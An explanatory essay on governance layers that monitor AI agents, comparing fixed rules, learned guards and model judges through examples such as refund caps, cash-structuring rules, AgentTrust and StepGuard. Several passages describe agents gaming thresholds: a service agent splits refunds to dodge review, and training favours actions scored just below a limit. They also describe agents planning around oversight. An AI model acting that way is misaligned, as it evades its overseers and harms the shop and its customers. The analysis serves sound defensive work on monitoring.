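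The tests did not compare ReGuard with a written fallback. Engineers could probably calculate a shield for this car, which moves at a constant speed around two round obstacles, if they had its exact position. In the shopping test, the written rule "remove the most expensive remaining item" always gives the lowest possible total, so it would have done at least as well as ReGuard and GPT-4o, which each succeeded from seven of the eight starting carts. Learning is more valuable where nobody can write down the recovery in advance, although ReGuard's training required a simulator that reliably showed which outcomes were safe.

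Pandya and colleagues give no formal guarantee for ReGuard. When they tested it driving alone, it recognized only 56 percent of the actions from which its own steering then failed to recover. Because it overestimated its ability to recover, it may sometimes step in too late as a guardrail. The switch in a Simplex system avoids this error if engineers have correctly established what the fallback can do, which is much easier for a simple controller than for a trained language model.

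## How fixed thresholds are gamed

Customers and AI agents can learn where a limit is and change what they do, unlike rain, which falls into a tank at the same rate wherever engineers set the filter's limit.

The shop's gate would block a single claim for $990. Ten claims for $99 each all pass under its $100 limit, and they cost the shop the same. A cap of $300 per account per day stops the fourth claim, since three come to $297 and a fourth would bring the total to $396. But the thief can spread the claims over more accounts or more days, and each repair requires the layer to record more:

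| Rules in force | What the layer has to record | How $990 can still go out |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per refund | The amount | Ten refunds of $99 |
| Also $300 per account per day | Each account's total for the day | Four accounts, or one account over four days |
| Also $300 per address per day | Which accounts share an address | Four addresses, or one address over four days |
| Also $300 per address per month | A month of refunds for every address | Four addresses |

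The caps are simple enough to write in Ray's restricted rule language, but knowing which accounts belong to the same person is much harder. Wider caps also stop more honest customers. For example, a cap per address treats a student residence with 200 rooms as one household.

This can happen without anyone intending to get around the limit. Suppose the shop trains its customer-service agent to close complaints quickly. A refund of $180 waits in the queue, while two refunds of $90 go out at once, so an agent that learns by trial and error will tend to split the payment. Even if the customer is honest, the clerk loses the time to review the claim that the delay was meant to provide.

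### Goodhart's law at the refund desk

Both examples fall under Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cares about a goal but can only measure a proxy for it, and who permits whatever falls on the right side of a threshold. The gate works the same way, using refund size as its proxy for harm. Three of the four failures described in the paper apply directly to the gate.

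In a regressional failure, the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so anyone who selects by the proxy also selects for the error. For example, some small refund requests are fraudulent, and the gate passes them even if no customer knows the limit. This problem shrinks as the proxy becomes more accurate and disappears only if the proxy is exact.

An extremal failure occurs when behavior moves outside the range in which the proxy worked. Small refunds may have carried little risk when customers typed out one or two complaints a year, but the shop can infer little from that about software that files forty a day. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behavior can change sharply as a system scales up.

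An adversarial failure involves a second party with different aims, such as the thief who asks for $99 because the limit is $100. Manheim and Garrabrant also classify the cobra effect as adversarial. It is named after a supposed episode in colonial India, when officials paid for dead cobras and people bred them for the money. The service agent that splits refunds is similar, since the shop created the incentive by rewarding speed.

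The damage depends on how hard someone optimizes against the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant therefore consider these effects especially important for AI, which makes a thorough search easy.

### Rules that follow the whole path

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, extend the idea of a cumulative cap to everything an agent does. They start from the observation that many violations consist of a sequence of actions. An agent may read a confidential database, and it may email someone outside the company, but doing one after the other could leak the data. Each of their policies is a deterministic function:

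π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

Here A is the agent's registered identity, P is the path of steps it has completed, s\* is the action it now proposes, and Σ is a ledger of facts about all the organization's agents. The number is supposed to be the probability that the action violates the policy. An ordinary permission list is the special case that depends only on the agent and the type of action.

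For most policies, the layer can keep a few running values instead of rereading the whole path at every step. These values include the number of steps so far, whether a person has given approval, and the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read. The ledger, a record shared across agents, covers cases that no single path reveals. If two service agents each refund $297 to the same address, only the ledger shows the total of $594.

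The layer then combines the scores into the probability that the action violates at least one policy:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give v ≈ 0.50. If the operator sets the intervention threshold at 0.4, the layer stops this action, although none of the three policies would have stopped it alone. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a large set of policies could block useful work this way. The formula also treats violations of different policies as independent, so a fact that triggers three policies is counted three times.

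A path-dependent rule closes many gaps, but it still has a threshold, and an agent can stay under it. Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents do not model the governance layer and plan around it, which they consider reasonable for current agents but fragile. The assumption may also protect less than it seems to, because an agent can learn to stay under the threshold without planning to. If developers reward completed tasks and count blocked ones as failures, training will favor paths that score just below the threshold.

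An agent's behavior can also drift in small steps, each within tolerance, until it is far from where it started. In the implementation that Kaptein and colleagues describe, the shared ledger takes a moment to update, so it may miss violations when many agents act at once. Four $99 refunds that arrive together could each pass because the ledger still shows a total of zero. The paper reports no experiments, and two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, the company developing the implementation.

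### Cash deposits below $10,000

US bank reporting rules have gone through a similar series of repairs. Since 1972 the Treasury has required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, and people who want to avoid the report split larger sums, a practice known as structuring. In a case described by FinCEN, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a depositor learned about the report from a bank teller and began making deposits below the limit. The pattern was conspicuous enough that several banks in one county noticed and reported deposits of between $9,000 and $9,900. His cash deposits came to more than $540,000, and a jury convicted him of nearly 60 felony charges.

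*Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traces attempts to fix the rule that banks report cash transactions over $10,000. In 1987 the Treasury began requiring banks to add up a person's cash transactions across branches over a business day. FinCEN has pointed out that deposits of $9,900 on several different days still avoid this requirement. In 1992 Congress authorized the Treasury to require reports of suspicious activity, which now cover structuring, the practice of splitting transactions to stay under the threshold.

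The definition of structuring no longer depends on a number. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), it covers cash transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions and on one or more days, if their purpose is to evade the reporting requirement. A deposit close to $10,000 does not by itself require a suspicious activity report. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer is avoiding the rule. A fixed rule can flag a pattern of deposits but cannot determine their purpose from the amounts, so applying this definition requires judgment.

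Keeping the wider record is also expensive. Financial institutions filed about 167 million reports on large cash transactions in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and GAO found that law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's portal. One large bank told GAO that it records the identity of anyone who deposits $500 or more, because of how it interprets the rule on adding up transactions.

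Criminals can also avoid the report without splitting their cash, for example by mixing it with the takings of a restaurant, where a large deposit looks normal. In *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash?*, Ruehsen and Murphy (2024) reasoned that more criminals would turn to structuring when the pandemic closed such businesses. Reports of suspected structuring did rise in 2020. Statistical tests placed the shift in June for money service businesses and in August for banks, although the banks' increase began in April.

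Ruehsen and Murphy acknowledge that institutions may have searched harder, and a count of reports does not measure the money involved. But if their explanation is right, a lot of criminal cash was getting past the $10,000 rule before 2020 without leaving a pattern of split deposits. Similarly, a shop that sees no cluster of $99 refunds may still be cheated.

### A rush to sell before the halt

A threshold can also change the behavior of people who have nothing to hide. On January 1, 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock market. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved 5 percent from its previous close, and for the day if it moved 7 percent.

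On January 4, the first trading day, the index reached the 5 percent limit at 1:12 p.m. and the 7 percent limit at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On January 7, it reached the two limits at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., with about a minute of trading in between. Regulators suspended the breaker starting the next day.

Many commentators blamed the circuit breaker itself. Traders who fear that a halt will lock them in may sell earlier, which pushes the index toward the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, tests for it in second-by-second data on stock index futures and finds mixed results. As the index fell toward the limit, further price decreases became no more likely and volatility stayed about the same. But sudden price jumps became more likely, and traders'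 demand for liquidity rose while the supply did not.

Jian and colleagues also examined a period without a breaker in which the index moved far enough to have triggered one, and found that the distance to the would-be limit had no significant effect on jumps. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, by Kim, Suardi and Zhao, likewise concludes that the breakers failed to stabilize the market and that liquidity imbalances influenced the magnet effect near the triggers.

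The selling may instead have come from the expected end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, which regulators had imposed after the 2015 crash and which was due to expire on January 8. *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (Monash Lens, 2017) reports that some analysts expected these shareholders to sell more than 1 trillion yuan of shares, which gave everyone else a reason to sell first. Research on daily price limits for single shares also gives the critics only limited support. *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* (VoxChina) reports that earlier studies found that prices accelerate toward the upper limit, with a weaker tendency toward the lower one. The weaker tendency is the relevant one here, because both January halts followed falls.

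The expiring ban better explains why many people wanted to sell that week than why jumps became more likely close to the limit. Some people therefore probably rushed to sell before the halt, but two days of halts are too few to show how large that rush was.

The refund desk could cause a rush of its own if it slows payments as the month's total approaches a budget. Customers who know about the budget have a reason to claim early in the month, including some who would otherwise have tried to get their kettles repaired.

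### Does adaptation stop the gaming?

An adaptive layer can respond sooner. The rule on daily totals came fifteen years after the $10,000 limit. A layer that retrains every night could react to a cluster of $99 refunds within a day, perhaps by lowering the limit to $80. But customers could then request $79 refunds, and more of the honest claims would wait in the queue.

*How strong are international standards in practice?* (Nershi, 2025) studied cryptocurrency exchanges, which were supposed to adapt to risk. International standards require exchanges to screen customers who trade $1,000 or €1,000 or more. They also require a "risk-based approach", which means looking for the risks in their own business and responding to them. For example, an exchange that noticed many trades just below the threshold could start screening smaller trades.

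Nershi analyzed trades on 22 exchanges over about two months in 2020. For each group of exchanges, she compared the number of trades just below the threshold with the number she estimated would normally occur at that size. Exchanges that screened only above a threshold mostly had two to three times as many trades just below it as expected, and up to eight times as many for Bitcoin sold for yen. Trades between Ethereum and yen showed no excess. When the British Virgin Islands adopted a $1,000 threshold during the study period, the share of Bitcoin trades near $1,000 that fell in the last $10 below it rose by 7.6 percentage points relative to unregulated exchanges.

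The excess persisted although every exchange under the new standards was supposed to watch for such risks. This is weak evidence about what a capable adaptive agent would do, because the exchanges had little guidance and two months is a short time. But it does show that easily visible gaming can occur even under a duty to adapt.

Exchanges that had to screen every customer showed no excess of trades just below $1,000. This simpler fixed rule removed the incentive to trade just below a limit, though the data cannot show whether it reduced money laundering. Screening a customer takes a one-time identity check, so screening everyone is fairly cheap. The shop could not examine every refund by hand as cheaply.

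A learned scorer that replaces the written limit can also be gamed. Suppose a fraud model scores 1,000 possible claims for risk, and the 990 honest ones score between 1 and 10. Nine of the ten fraudulent ones score 50, but the model mistakenly gives the tenth a 0. Someone who picks at random among the claims that score 10 or less will pick the fraudulent one about once in a thousand times, while a system that searches for the lowest score will pick it every time.

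In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the result of such a search depends on how the errors are distributed. If very large errors are rare but possible, optimizing the measure can be harmful. In the example, all the harm comes from one error of 50 points. If the model were never wrong by more than five points, an honest claim would have the lowest score. The shop can't tell which situation it is in from the average error rate, which is what developers usually report.

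*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) also cites evidence of this from real systems, including a collection of cases in which AI systems followed the letter of their instructions but not the intent, and an experiment that measured how strongly Goodhart's law affected a machine-learning system. These studies concern optimization in general, so they do not show how quickly a particular fraud model would fail. But an adaptive agent faces the problem in two ways, because others optimize against its judgments while it optimizes its own measure of refund losses.

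### Random inspection

The caps and path rules depend on the layer noticing that several small actions belong together. Random inspection does not. Suppose a clerk has time to examine one refund in ten and always recognizes a fraud when she examines it. If she takes every tenth refund and a thief knows the schedule, he can keep his claims out of those positions, and she will catch none of them. If she instead picks each refund with probability 0.1, her chance of catching at least one of ten frauds is

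1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

It makes no difference whether the ten claims come from one account or from ten, or whether they arrive on the same day.

Nershi suggests screening transactions at random, with a probability that depends on their size. The right formula can remove any advantage from splitting a transaction. If a refund of *a* dollars escapes examination with probability e^(−*a*/1000), a $99 refund has about a 9 percent chance of being examined. The chance that ten such refunds all escape is (e^(−0.099))¹⁰ = e^(−0.99), or 37 percent, the same as for a single $990 refund. Splitting the $990 into a hundred parts would give the same result.

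Random inspection works poorly against a single serious act. At a rate of one in ten, the clerk has a 10 percent chance of stopping an action that costs $500,000, so the layer should send her every such action. With small frauds, nine go out on average before she catches the first. She may also miss a fraud she inspects if its record looks harmless.

Random inspection gives up determinism but needs neither learning nor a goal. Auditors can still replay the layer's decisions if it records each random draw. The draws must be unpredictable, because a thief who can guess them knows when inspections will happen.

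Random sampling is useful for checks that are too slow or expensive to apply to every action, such as a clerk's examination or a model judge that takes a minute per case. It adds nothing to a rule that already checks every action. The gate compares each refund with the $100 limit, so comparing a random tenth of them with the same limit again would catch no more fraud.

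## What fixed rules miss in new situations

When a fixed rule fails in a new situation, the cause is often a field missing from the record. A clerk who inspects a refund can look at the photograph, the customer's letters and the returned kettle, but the gate checks only the fields in its record. A more capable layer with the same fields would fail too.

Suppose the shop's agent exports customer data 1,000 times a month, mostly to the accountant and the courier, and 10 of the exports are harmful. The layer records only which tool the agent used and how many rows it exported, and all 1,000 exports match on both. A deterministic rule f gives the verdict f(r) for a record r. If a harmless export a and a harmful export b leave the same record, then

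r(a) = r(b), so f(r(a)) = f(r(b))

whatever f is. The rule can allow all the exports or block them all. The table compares these options with a coin toss and with a judge that sees more context, catches 90 percent of the harmful exports and wrongly stops 2 percent of the harmless ones. The judge's rates are invented.

| Layer | Harmful exports let through | Harmless exports stopped |
|---|---|---|
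| Rule that allows this record | 10 | 0 |
| Rule that blocks this record | 0 | 990 |
| Coin toss for each export | 5 | 495 |
| Judge that sees more context | 1 | about 20 |

The judge stops about 29 exports a month, and only 9 of them are harmful. It still has the lowest expected loss if missing a harmful export is between about 2 and 970 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Below that range, the shop would do better to allow every export, and above it, to block every export.

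### Information and adaptation

The judge has this advantage because it receives extra context. If it received only the tool and the number of rows, all 1,000 inputs would be identical, and it could do no better than the other three layers. A fixed rule with the right extra field could also match the judge. Suppose the layer records whether the recipient is on the shop's list of business partners, and 9 of the 10 harmful exports and 2 percent of the harmless ones go to unlisted recipients. Without any learning, a rule that blocks exports to unlisted recipients would then miss 1 harmful export and wrongly block about 20 harmless ones.

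The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby argued in *The Black Box*, a chapter of his *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), that someone who studies a sealed box from outside can learn only what they could find by rearranging the log of its inputs and outputs. If the same recorded state leads to different results, Ashby's first remedy is to record more variables. For example, a chemist may find a system unpredictable until he takes traces of chloride into account. The other remedy is to stop trying to predict single cases and look for regularities in the averages.

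Fixed rules for an AI agent may not account for where a piece of text appeared. Li and colleagues point out that an instruction in a website's official interface is generally more reliable than the same words in a user review. A governance layer that receives the words without their location can't use this difference.

Adaptation solves another problem, which is that the right verdict for a record can change over time. If thieves take over the accountant's mailbox in June, exports to that address become harmful even though their records look the same as in May. A layer that learns from reported thefts could start blocking these exports after a few reports, while a fixed rule would allow them until someone edited it. Until those reports arrive, though, the learning layer would allow the exports too.

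A model judge can also interpret free text and find distinctions that nobody has managed to write as a condition on fields. It could therefore help with requirements that are hard to write as fixed rules, such as never inventing a refund policy. Interpreting text doesn't require learning during use either.

### Written rules and model judges in AgentTrust

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of rules and judges in unfamiliar cases. It describes a layer that checks agents' commands, database queries and other actions, and can allow an action, allow it with a warning, hold it for a person to review, or block it.

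Yang divides dangerous actions into two classes. Lexical threats contain recognizable text, such as a command that deletes everything on a disk. Semantic threats resemble harmless actions but differ in destination, content or purpose. For example, an agent might use the same tool to send usage statistics to a monitoring service or stolen passwords to an attacker. Yang argues that no number of rules can separate such pairs.

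To test this, Yang started with 170 written rules and added another set for cloud services and software-building systems, written while consulting examples of the threats. The test used 189 other actions. A second person relabeled them without seeing the original labels, and the two sets agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

| Decision maker | Correct verdicts | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed |
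|---|---|---|---|
| 170 written rules | 48.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| The same rules plus the extra set | 56.1% | 22.4% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek | 69.8% | 31.0% | 5.7% |

The extra rules raised accuracy by eight points but did not improve it in the three categories Yang highlights as dependent on intent. Accuracy stayed at 29 percent for databases, 50 percent for software packages, and 59 percent for monitoring tools, where many harmless actions look suspicious. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 86, 80, and 78 percent in the same categories.

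The evidence that rules can't cross this boundary is weaker than Yang suggests. The extra rules improved results in two other categories labeled semantic, from 52 to 65 percent for network traffic and from 36 to 48 percent for software-building systems. The categories are also small, averaging about 24 actions each (189 across eight categories). The extra rules cut the share of dangerous actions missed from 52.9 to 33.3 percent without flagging more harmless ones, which could matter more to an operator than overall accuracy.

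The argument proves less than it seems to. In one of Yang's examples, an agent reads a stored password either to fix a fault or to steal it, and the command can be identical in both cases. Neither a rule nor a judge could tell the two apart from the command alone. In most of the other examples the text differs, for instance in the address that receives the data. Rules could in principle separate those cases, but they are hard to write because the text needs interpretation.

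The written rules did better on familiar actions. On 630 actions from an earlier benchmark, they were right 95.4 percent of the time, compared with 91.0 percent for the best judge, although developers had patched the rules since that benchmark first appeared. GPT-5.5 flagged 19.7 percent of the harmless actions there, nearly three times its rate on the 189 new ones. The best result came from applying the written rules first, then letting Claude Sonnet 4.6 make a verdict stricter, but never more lenient, when it was confident. This raised accuracy to 98.3 percent and cut misses from 6.1 to 0.9 percent without increasing false alarms.

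On the 189 unfamiliar actions, however, the same kind of combination reached only about 78 percent, because it kept the rules' false alarms. Letting the judge lead worked better. Yang chose the arrangement separately for each data set, but a deployed layer would have to detect when its traffic had become unfamiliar.

### What the self-updating design added

The judges in the table do not learn during use, but Yang also designed a layer that does. When the judge finds a danger that fixed text can identify, the layer writes a new rule so that it doesn't have to call the judge next time. It stores other cases as precedents for the judge to read when a similar action comes up.

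Reusing the stored verdict directly did not work. On the 98 semantic actions in the test set, this was right only about 58 percent of the time, roughly what chance would give, because the closest match to a harmful action is often its harmless twin. Giving the judge the precedents as background worked better, but only if the layer was selective about which ones it kept:

| Precedents given to the judge | Accuracy on the 98 semantic actions |
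|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| The judge's own past verdicts | 72% |
| Only verdicts on which two judges agreed | 84% |
| Verdicts known to be correct | 79% |

With unfiltered precedents, accuracy on the monitoring category fell from 81 to 78 percent because the judge was reading its own past mistakes. The filter prevented this, but it discarded 38 percent of the candidate precedents and required a second judge. The filtered precedents did five points better than the correct ones, which is odd. The filter may have kept clearer cases, but with 98 actions, the gap could also be chance.

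Yang then simulated the whole system on 30 streams of 1,500 actions. The share of actions sent to the judge fell from 50 to 44 percent, and accuracy on the semantic cases rose from 71 to 80 percent. Overall accuracy rose only from 84 to 85 percent, because the layer already handled most of the other cases correctly. On the 189 unfamiliar actions, replacing the original rules with a judge that doesn't learn raised accuracy by 37 points. Most of the measured gain therefore came from interpretation rather than adaptation.

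These figures may not carry over to real use. Yang, an independent researcher working alone, used curated examples, and the simulation replayed earlier verdicts instead of running the judge again. Yang set the confidence thresholds by hand, separately for each model provider. No attacker in the study adapted to the layer, and a replay cannot show what happens when new rules and precedents all inherit the errors of one judge. The simulation may also underestimate the benefit of learning, because adaptation is meant for changing threats and the mix of threats in the streams stayed the same.

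A fixed layer can use a model's interpretation without learning. In *ActGov*, for example, a language model fills in part of the record. On AgentDyn, agents running on DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 60.0 percent of their tasks with ActGov, and 0.7 percent of attacks succeeded. With Progent, they completed 21.7 percent, and 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded. ActGov's results relied on rules that GPT-5.5 drafted over ten rounds and people reviewed. The researchers also split the attack cases between preparation and testing, so the rules may have been developed on the same user tasks they were tested on.

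### Learned guards outside their training

Yang's judges were large general-purpose models. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several smaller models trained specifically as guards and found that they do not always stay accurate when the setting changes. One guard, AgentDoG, is a further-trained version of a small model from the Qwen family. The extra training raised average accuracy on completed runs from 70.5 to 74.1 percent, but lowered accuracy from 79.3 to 52.5 percent when the task was to judge single actions before they ran, which is what a governance layer does.

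Qwen3-Guard, which screens text in conversations, classified 80 percent of actions correctly on one benchmark but detected essentially none of the unsafe actions on another.

The guards also made very different kinds of error. AgentDoG recognized 98.8 percent of unsafe actions but only 26.5 percent of safe ones. TS-Guard recognized 74.7 percent of unsafe actions and 94.4 percent of safe ones. If these rates held for the shop's 1,000 exports, AgentDoG would catch almost every harmful export but wrongly stop about 730 harmless ones, while TS-Guard would miss two or three harmful exports and wrongly stop about 55 harmless ones. Both are learned guards, so the effect of replacing rules with a model depends heavily on which model the operator chooses.

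Zheng and colleagues built a guard, StepGuard, to deal with this imbalance. They generated pairs of runs that share the same history until one takes a safe action and the other an unsafe one, along with harmless runs that use the same tools. These examples make it harder for the guard to treat a tool's name as a sign of danger. Later in training, they gave more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the guard got wrong more often.

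StepGuard transferred to new risks fairly well. A version trained on only two sources of risk, harmful requests from users and instructions planted in outside content, was right 74.9 percent of the time on six other sources. The untrained model scored 49.6 percent on those six, and a version trained on all eight sources scored 76.8 percent. This is good evidence that a learned guard can handle risks it wasn't trained on. However, all eight sources came from one benchmark, whose list of tools and risks also guided the training data, so the new cases still resembled the training cases in form.

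When StepGuard supervised a working agent, 1.2 percent of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 9.3 percent on the more open-ended AgentDyn. On AgentHarm, where some users directly ask for harmful things, StepGuard cut the agent's score for malicious actions from 22.8 to 3.4, but the completion rate for harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9 to 52.8 percent. Zheng and colleagues did not test StepGuard against attackers who adapt to it, and they offer no formal guarantee.

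### Ashby's law and the safe default

Critics of simple controllers often cite Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds that a controller needs enough different responses to handle the variety of disturbances it faces. By this reasoning, a layer with three verdicts would seem unable to control an agent that can propose thousands of different actions.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as

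V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the controller's responses, and V(E) the variety that remains in the outcomes the controller is trying to keep steady. K is the variety that disappears without any response from the controller, which engineers call buffering. Subtraction makes sense here if variety is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. With 12 kinds of disturbance, three responses and no buffering, at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes remain, and the controller wanted only one.

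The derivation assumes that the same response to two different disturbances leads to two different outcomes. Blocking breaks this assumption at the refund desk. Whether the gate blocks a $600 refund, a bulk export or an action nobody has seen before, the outcome is the same because nothing happens. Blocking can therefore handle an unlimited variety of proposals, as long as the process is safe when left alone.

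Principia Cybernetica Web likewise warns that the popular version of the law, which leaves out K, "does not hold in general". Its example is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

The law does apply to a car on a highway, where blocking a steering command can lead to many different outcomes, most of them bad. It also applies to the refund desk if the shop counts usefulness among the outcomes. Blocking an honest claim and blocking a fraudulent one both keep the money in the account, but blocking the honest one loses the shop a customer, so the gate has to tell the two apart to handle both correctly. *Law of Requisite Variety*, a second entry on the same site, gives a reading of the law that fits this case better, which is that the available information limits how well a controller can select its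 responses. Adding more verdicts would not help the gate if it lacked the information to choose among them.

### Allow by default or block by default

When an action matches no rule, the layer applies a default. An allow-by-default layer blocks only the actions on its forbidden list, so new kinds of harm get through. A block-by-default layer stops these, but it also stops honest users from doing anything legitimate that isn't on its permitted list. The operator is more likely to hear about wrongly blocked actions than wrongly allowed ones, because customers complain when their refunds are blocked, while people who get fraudulent refunds don't report them.

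*ActGov* blocks by default, and its evaluation measured how this affects task completion by testing rules prepared on one benchmark against the tasks of another. The agent again ran on DeepSeek-v4-pro, and the completion figures come from runs without an attack.

| Tasks | Rules prepared on | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | No layer | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | AgentDyn | 60.0% | 0.7% |
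| AgentDyn | AgentDojo | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | No layer | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | AgentDojo | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | AgentDyn | 22.4% | 0.0% |

No attack succeeded in unfamiliar situations, but the agent could do little work in them. If layers are compared at equal usefulness, one that leaves 10 percent of the tasks possible can't be called safer than one that leaves 60 percent. The more restrictive layer does give the operator a safe starting point for adding permissions, which is useful if new kinds of task are rare.

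The better default depends on the costs. Let q be the chance that an action of a new kind is harmful, M the cost of a miss and B the cost of a false block. Allowing costs qM on average and blocking costs (1 − q)B, so allowing is cheaper if

q < B/(M + B)

With the invented figures for the shop of $80 for a fraudulent refund and $50 for a wrongly stopped one, the gate should allow a new kind of small refund unless the chance of fraud, q, exceeds 38 percent. If wrongly allowing a request could cost $500,000, the break-even chance is about 1 in 10,000. Nobody knows q for an action that has never occurred, but the operator often knows the largest loss a tool can cause. A sensible layer can therefore allow new requests by default through a tool that can pay out at most $100 and block them by default through a tool that can delete the customer database. This assumes the $100 cap also covers repeated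 use, since an agent can split a large payment into small ones.

Holding a new action for human review is a compromise, and Yang's layer relies on it heavily. In the simulation, the layer never blocked a harmless action outright. But harmless actions held for review are still delayed, and a long queue may soon build up if one person has to review every new action.

Blocking by default stops only actions that are not on the list of permitted actions. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith raises the wider worry that a more capable system may find harmful plans that no rule writer foresaw.

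### A false sensor reading in the Boeing 737 MAX

A fixed controller can also do serious harm when it acts on false data. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them higher and further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added a program called MCAS. If the flaps were up, the pilots were flying by hand, and a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down.

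MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, had no goal, did not learn, and could move the tail only a limited distance each time it activated. On October 29, 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 falsely indicated a steep angle, and MCAS pushed the nose down again and again while the pilots tried to raise it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed on March 10, 2019, after another false reading, killing 157.

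The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. With one sensor, a false reading of a steep angle looks the same as a true one. The limit on each movement also offered little protection, because MCAS could start again after the pilots had corrected the previous movement.

MCAS issued its own commands, unlike a gate that can only allow, dampen or block. A refund desk's gate with a false reading would at worst pay a fraudulent claim or refuse an honest customer. The accidents are therefore a warning about more powerful fixed controllers, such as the filter that can reverse a tank's pump. A learning controller that relied on the same single sensor would have received the same false reading.

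Boeing's revised version adds three fixed rules. The system compares the two sensors and does nothing if they disagree by too much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't push the nose down so far that the pilots are unable to pull it back up.

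## Who writes the rules and who changes them

Boeing had not yet replaced the original MCAS rules when the second aircraft crashed, 132 days after the first. A layer of fixed rules adapts only when people notice a harm, then draft, test, approve and install a rule against it.

Harm continues through all five stages. Suppose thieves find a gap in the refund desk's rules and use it twice a day. If the shop takes ten days to install a new rule, it pays 20 fraudulent refunds, which cost $1,600 at $80 each. The table splits the delay into stages, using invented times in days.

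| Who does the work | Notice | Draft | Test | Approve | Install | Fraudulent refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| A language model drafts, people do the rest | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| A model notices the fraud and drafts, people do the rest | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| A model does everything and installs its own rules | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

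Faster drafting prevents only four fraudulent refunds. Noticing the fraud sooner prevents another six, and a model that reads every complaint can do this without being able to change the rules. Letting the model install its own rules prevents eight more, worth $640, but then no person checks those rules. If a bad rule blocked all 400 of the shop's honest refunds for a day, at $50 each, it would cost $20,000. Skipping the human checks therefore loses money if it raises the chance of such a rule by more than 3.2 percentage points per revision.

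Thieves with good software might exploit the gap hundreds of times in an hour, before anyone could revise the rule. A daily cap on total refunds, set in advance, would limit the loss while people work on the new rule.

### Turning a requirement into a rule

Even before anyone writes code, a draft rule may not say what the operator intended. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes writing each requirement as a record with seven entries: who acts, what kind of action it is, what it affects, under what condition, what the layer decides, what evidence it keeps, and who is accountable for the rule. The last entry matters for revision because a rule without an owner is likely to stay in force after it stops making sense.

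Koch gives the example of an agent that buys supplies for a company. "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" is easy to convert into a check, because the layer can look up the vendor before the order goes out. "Supplier ranking should remain fair" doesn't convert easily, so Koch leaves it to the design of the ranking, regular audits and human review.

A language model asked to turn the fairness requirement into a rule would probably still produce one, such as "no supplier receives more than 30 percent of orders". The rule would run without errors but could be unfair to the best supplier. Koch uses the term policy fidelity for whether a control preserves the original meaning or narrows it into a misleading shortcut. An approver therefore has to check that the code works and also compare the draft with the requirement. Koch offers a method for doing this but no experiment on how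 well it works.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Even a well-meant rule can do enormous damage when it is installed, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did. CrowdStrike's product Falcon runs on customers' computers, watches what programs do and can block them. The company's engineers update it with new detection rules. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in September 2024 that CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 such updates a day. He also said that AI had not decided to release the faulty one.

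In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to its Falcon security software to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the rule type's definition listed 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed the mismatch, because the early rules and the 12 automated test cases all accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never looked for the missing value.

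On July 19, the company sent out a rule that required something specific in that field. Its validation software compared the rule with the definition, found 21 fields in both, and passed it. On customers' machines, Falcon tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

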